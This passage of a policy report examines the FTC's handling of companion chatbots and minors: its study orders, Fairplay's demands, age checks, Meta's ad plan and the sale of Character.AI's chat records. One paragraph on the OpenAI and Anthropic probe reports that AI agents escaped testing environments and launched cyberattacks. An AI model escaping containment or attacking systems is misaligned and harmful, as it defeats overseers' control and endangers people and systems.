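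When the FTC announced its orders, Character.AI told the Associated Press that it had built "an entirely new under-18 experience", added a tool for parents and put disclaimers in every chat. Seven weeks later, it promised to keep minors off the chatbots altogether. Golin took this as recognition that "relational chatbots are not safe for minors", but Character.AI was also facing lawsuits and a federal study, and could have made the decision to limit its legal risk.

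The pledge counts against the view that only laws work, because the company had promised roughly what Fairplay wanted without any new federal rule. The promise also went further than anything the FTC could have required through a study. Golin responded that companies such as Instagram make announcements under government pressure and bad publicity, then usually fail to live up to them. He gave no examples in the statement.

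There is a better argument for Golin's demand for "a legal standard for all AI companies". Character.AI could reverse its pledge, which did not bind any other company. A teen who lost access to a favorite character could look for a similar one on another app, which would then benefit from not having made a pledge. The FTC could treat a broken pledge as deception, but that gives companies an incentive to promise as little as possible.

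### How other advocates reacted

Public Citizen, which had signed the letter to Meta, agreed with Golin about voluntary promises. In *FTC's AI Chatbots Investigation Must Be Catalyst for Stronger, Enforceable Guardrails*, published on the day of the announcement, the group's advocate J.B. Branch called the study "urgently needed" but asked Congress for enforceable rules. He also urged lawmakers to reject the SANDBOX Act, Senator Ted Cruz's bill to let AI companies obtain exemptions from regulations. Branch worried that Congress might waive the protections the FTC was asking about.

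In its statement, the Tech Justice Law Project called the orders "a welcome step" and did not ask for legislation. It had already sued Character.AI and OpenAI on behalf of parents whose children had died. Unlike a study, a lawsuit can bring a family compensation, but the family has to show that the company is legally responsible for what happened.

### How well the questions matched Fairplay's demands

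The FTC's orders match the Gemini letters most closely on data, because the FTC asked about both of the letters' concerns, other internal uses of children's data and sharing it with third parties.

Fairplay had also wanted Google to produce research showing that Gemini was safe for children. The FTC ordered companies to hand over all their research on their chatbots' harms, including the number and ages of the people in each study. FTC staff should be able to tell from Google's answer whether it had ever studied children under 13. Google's plans for increasing use could also show whether it had designed Gemini to hold children's attention, which the letters did not prove.

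The orders match Fairplay's main legal complaint less closely. Fairplay argued that Google needed fresh parental consent before giving children Gemini. Companies had to report the dates of any material changes in how they handled personal information and describe each product's age restrictions, but the FTC did not ask when or how parents had consented. FTC staff would probably have to ask more questions or open a separate investigation to decide whether Google broke COPPA.

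For Meta, the questions about sexual conversations directly address what the Journal had reported. No question is specifically about bots that pose as children or teens, which Fairplay wanted Meta to remove, although a full list of characters would probably reveal some of them.

The study could not force Meta to remove those bots or Google to suspend Gemini for children. The FTC also set no safety standard for chatbots, so a company could confidentially admit that it had done no testing on minors and keep offering them the product.

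## What has the FTC done since, and is it what Fairplay wanted?

By early December 2026, the FTC had not published its study of companion chatbots or announced a case over Gemini. It had brought several cases over children's data, made it easier for companies to check users' ages, and opened a broad investigation of AI companies. Fairplay signed another two letters asking the agency to do more, while Golin's statements in 2026 called for new laws.

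### The unfinished study

In June 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that he expected to release the report "sometime next year". He said these studies usually take the agency about five years, so 2027 would be quick. He had picked only a few companies so that the report would not describe an industry that had since changed.

Ferguson said the companies were cooperating and the FTC was already receiving data. But the companies had been given 45 days to respond to the orders, and nine months had passed. FTC staff may have granted extensions or accepted answers in stages.

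He hopes the findings will help Congress and the states, which have had to rely mostly on anecdotes and prominent incidents. Legislators are already acting without waiting for the findings. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously backed a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots, and by June at least seven states had restricted how chatbots interact with minors, according to MLex.

Ferguson also plans to use the study in enforcement. He wants to learn how chatbots work and what consumers expect of them, then judge whether companies' claims are false. This ties the study to later cases more closely than DLA Piper described. He said he respected Florida's attorney general for suing OpenAI that month, but he would not do the same yet: "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement."

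This is nearly the opposite of Fairplay's demand for proof of safety first, because Ferguson would leave the products on the market while the agency learns about them.

His caution has extended to undoing an earlier case. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a consent order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. Christopher Mufarrige, the director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, defended that decision in a March speech, arguing that the original complaint did not show that injury was likely and ignored the tool's benefits (Mufarrige, 2026, *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*). He objected to condemning a technology because someone might misuse it. A companion chatbot differs because the company's own product talks with the child, but the FTC would probably still want good evidence of injury before it called a companion unfair.

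FTC officials described a similar approach at a privacy conference in spring 2026. They said they would ask whether a service's design harms children, what causes the harm, and whether Section 5 covers that cause. In *FTC's "Top Priority"*, the law firm Loeb & Loeb expected the officials to look for false or incomplete statements about children's privacy.

### No public case over Gemini

The FTC has brought cases much like the one Fairplay wanted it to bring against Google. It accused the robot toy maker Apitor of letting a third party in China collect children's locations without parental consent. It also sued the maker of Sendit, an anonymous messaging app, over children's data. Disney agreed to pay $10 million after the FTC alleged that it had mislabeled YouTube videos, causing the platform to collect children's data without consent. A federal judge approved the settlement in December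 2025, according to the FTC.

In March, Mufarrige cited all three cases as evidence that the agency was protecting children, but he did not mention Gemini. The FTC could be investigating Google privately, and Google's answers to the study could prompt further questions. But Google now says parents must turn Gemini on before children can use it, so a case would mostly concern the original rollout. The FTC could still seek penalties for that period if it found that Google had lacked valid consent.

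### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Unlike the chatbot study, this is an inquiry into whether companies broke the law. When the FTC confirmed the investigation, it was preparing requests for documents and testimony from executives, according to Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026).

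The FTC's probe of AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, is not known to cover harm to minors. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) described a "broad probe" without mentioning minors. CBS News linked it to growing concern about AI safety and to incidents in which the two companies' AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped testing environments and launched cyberattacks. Two days before the probe was confirmed, Ferguson had warned that people would be held accountable for "rogue" AI, as Bolt (2026) reported in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*.

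The investigation could still cover minors, because Section 5 protects consumers of any age. Neither CBS nor ABC identified the conduct the FTC is examining, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). But Anthropic was not among the seven companies in the chatbot study, so companion chatbots are less likely to be the main concern.

### Meta's plan to use chats for advertising

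On October 1, 2025, Meta announced that, starting December 16, it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalize ads and other content. Fairplay and 35 other groups objected in EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), which they sent to the FTC on October 30.

The groups relied first on a 2020 FTC order against Meta, then called Facebook. It requires the company to assess the privacy risks of new practices, document its safeguards and avoid misrepresenting how it protects users' information. The order was a promising basis because a violation could bring civil penalties. But the groups did not show that Meta had skipped the assessment, and the company might be able to assess the risks properly, adopt some safeguards and go ahead.

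The groups also argued that the plan was deceptive and unfair under Section 5. They said people expect their private chats not to be used for advertising unless a company clearly tells them otherwise. Meta had announced the change in advance and emailed users, but the groups considered its explanation too vague. The deception argument would be stronger if Meta used conversations from before the announcement. In arguing that the plan was unfair, the groups stressed that Meta offered no opt-out. Meta could reply that people were free not to use the chatbot.

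Fairplay wanted the FTC to investigate, publish its findings and make Meta suspend the plan in the meantime, though an investigation alone could not have forced a suspension.

Another request mattered more for minors. The groups asked the FTC to finish work on its 2023 proposal to change the 2020 order so that Meta could no longer make money from minors' data. The FTC had put that proceeding on hold. The change would have protected teens, whom COPPA doesn't cover. The groups also wanted guidance that companies must get adults' permission before using their chats for advertising and must never use minors' chats that way.

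The FTC does not appear to have taken any of these steps publicly, and the following March, Mufarrige mentioned no case against Meta when he listed the agency's work on children.

### Letting companies check ages

COPPA generally requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's data, but a company may need a face scan or identity document to find out that a user is a child. On February 25, 2026, the FTC issued a policy statement that lets companies collect data for age checks without that consent, but only if they use the data for nothing else, keep it secure, delete it promptly and choose a method likely to be reasonably accurate.

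On March 18, Fairplay, EPIC and the Center for Digital Democracy asked the FTC to revise the statement. According to EPIC's *FTC Should Develop Privacy-Protective Age Assurance Standards, Leading Orgs Say* (2026), they argued that the statement sidestepped COPPA's consent requirement and set weaker standards for security and outside oversight than the FTC's own rules and guidance. They also objected to its deletion terms and its lack of safeguards against demographic bias. They wanted the agency to write a new COPPA rule on how to check ages while protecting privacy and free speech.

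Katharina Kopp of the Center for Digital Democracy said most big platforms, including Meta and Google, already know which users are children. If so, they have less need to collect new data. A company running a small companion app probably knows much less about its users.

Fairplay's position is awkward because the ban it wants on companions for minors depends on some kind of age check. Insisting on parental consent before every check would bring back the original problem. Its objections on security and deletion are easier to accept, because a company can check ages and still protect the data.

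Mufarrige had dismissed some criticism of the statement as "ill-informed" six days before the letter. He denied that the FTC was easing off on COPPA and promised "aggressive action" against companies that used the statement without following its conditions. There is no public sign that the agency has revised the statement.

### Golin looks to legislators

Golin did not mention the FTC when he responded to OpenAI's child safety plan in April 2026. In Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), he called the proposals "half-measures" that failed to address attachment disorders, sexual role-play and suicide. He wanted OpenAI to "get out of the way" of state bills on chatbots.

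The next month OpenAI endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). In Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI's Endorsement of KOSA* (2026), Golin welcomed the bill's momentum but said the endorsement did nothing about the dangers of OpenAI's own products. He again did not mention the FTC. His focus on legislation makes sense because Ferguson did not expect to finish even the study until 2027.

### Who gets Character.AI's chat records?

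Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, 13 months after the FTC ordered it to explain what it did with users' conversations. It could now sell those conversations as an asset. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that one bidder offered $10 million for a package that included the app and its chat histories. The offer depended on transferring the records without asking users again.

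Many of the chats came from minors. State officials counted 2.1 million US accounts whose users had declared they were under 18, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. The officials warned that Character.AI might have classified other minors' data as adult data. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office said the company had collected private conversations about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. Character.AI's 2025 pledge to keep minors off its chatbots would not, by itself, have deleted their earlier chats.

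Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for any buyer. The conditions included effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as therapists or doctors, and a ban on using chats to train AI beyond what users had agreed to. The attorneys general also reserved the right to oppose the sale and to ask for a consumer privacy ombudsman. They had little time, because the company had proposed an auction for November 23 and a court hearing on the sale for November 24.

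The FTC was not part of this coalition. Some of the states had been pursuing Character.AI during the federal study. Kentucky sued the company in January, alleging that it lacked meaningful age checks and effective chat filters, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI*.

A completed study could have given an earlier warning, since the orders covered how companies store and share conversations. If the FTC had reported in early 2026 that companies were keeping minors' chats for years, some parents might have asked for deletion, and legislators might have set limits. But the study would not have let the FTC block the sale or delete any records, and the report might not have revealed what Character.AI was doing, because the FTC is limited in what confidential information it can publish.

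A consent order could have done much more, such as requiring Character.AI to delete minors' chats or get new permission before transferring them. To get one, the FTC would have needed grounds for a case and the company's agreement. COPPA's limits on keeping data would not stop the sale of a fifteen-year-old's chats, because the law covers only children under 13.

### Is the FTC the right agency?

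The FTC has tried before to protect children from a whole category of marketing. In 1978 it proposed limiting television ads for sugary foods on children's programs. The Washington Post's editorial board warned that this would make the agency a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back the agency's powers. Keith Fentonmiller retells this history in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), but he is criticizing a different FTC proposal, a July 2026 policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems.

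If the FTC banned AI companions for minors by rule, the ban would resemble the 1978 plan because it too would restrict an entire industry to protect children. A lawsuit against one company over false claims or illegal data collection would resemble that plan much less. Mufarrige opposes "sweeping, economy-wide rules" without good evidence, but he supports narrow rules that address a clear problem. The chatbot study could provide that evidence.

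Fentonmiller's free speech argument is more serious. He cites *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the Supreme Court gave video games full First Amendment protection and struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors. If courts treat a companion's replies the same way, a ban on companions for minors could fail whether it came from the FTC, a state or Congress.

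Free speech protections may not stop the FTC from acting against companion chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Character.AI on free speech grounds. That early decision left open whether chatbots have free speech rights, so Website Planet overstated it as a ruling that they have none. The FTC can also avoid much of the problem by pursuing false advertising and misuse of data rather than what a chatbot says. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the July proposal on free speech grounds but still wanted the agency to concentrate on protecting consumers (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*).

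The July proposal seems inconsistent with Ferguson's caution about companions. The FTC said that companies may break the law if they train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*). Its theory is that users expect accuracy, so steering a chatbot toward another goal deceives them. Fairplay could borrow this theory, because a company that designs a companion to keep teens talking is also steering it toward a goal they may not expect. But the company could avoid liability with a clear disclosure, which might do little for a teen who was already attached to the companion.

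The lack of a privacy law for teens limits the FTC, though the agency has sometimes worked around it. In 2024 the anonymous messaging app NGL agreed to stop serving anyone under 18 to settle a lawsuit by the FTC and Los Angeles prosecutors, as Feiner reported for The Verge. In January 2025 the developer of the game Genshin Impact agreed not to sell randomized prizes to players under 16 without parental consent, according to Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*. The NGL settlement is close to what Fairplay wants for companion chatbots, and the agency got it without a new law. But it covered only one company, and the FTC reached both settlements under the previous administration.

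State laws can protect teens sooner, but Ambrose warns that nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety could produce a patchwork of rules that are hard to follow and protect children poorly. Congress could instead set one national standard for companion chatbots and have the FTC enforce it, as it did with COPPA. The agency would then no longer have to prove in every case that a chatbot had injured teens, and Congress could let the agency seek fines for a first violation.
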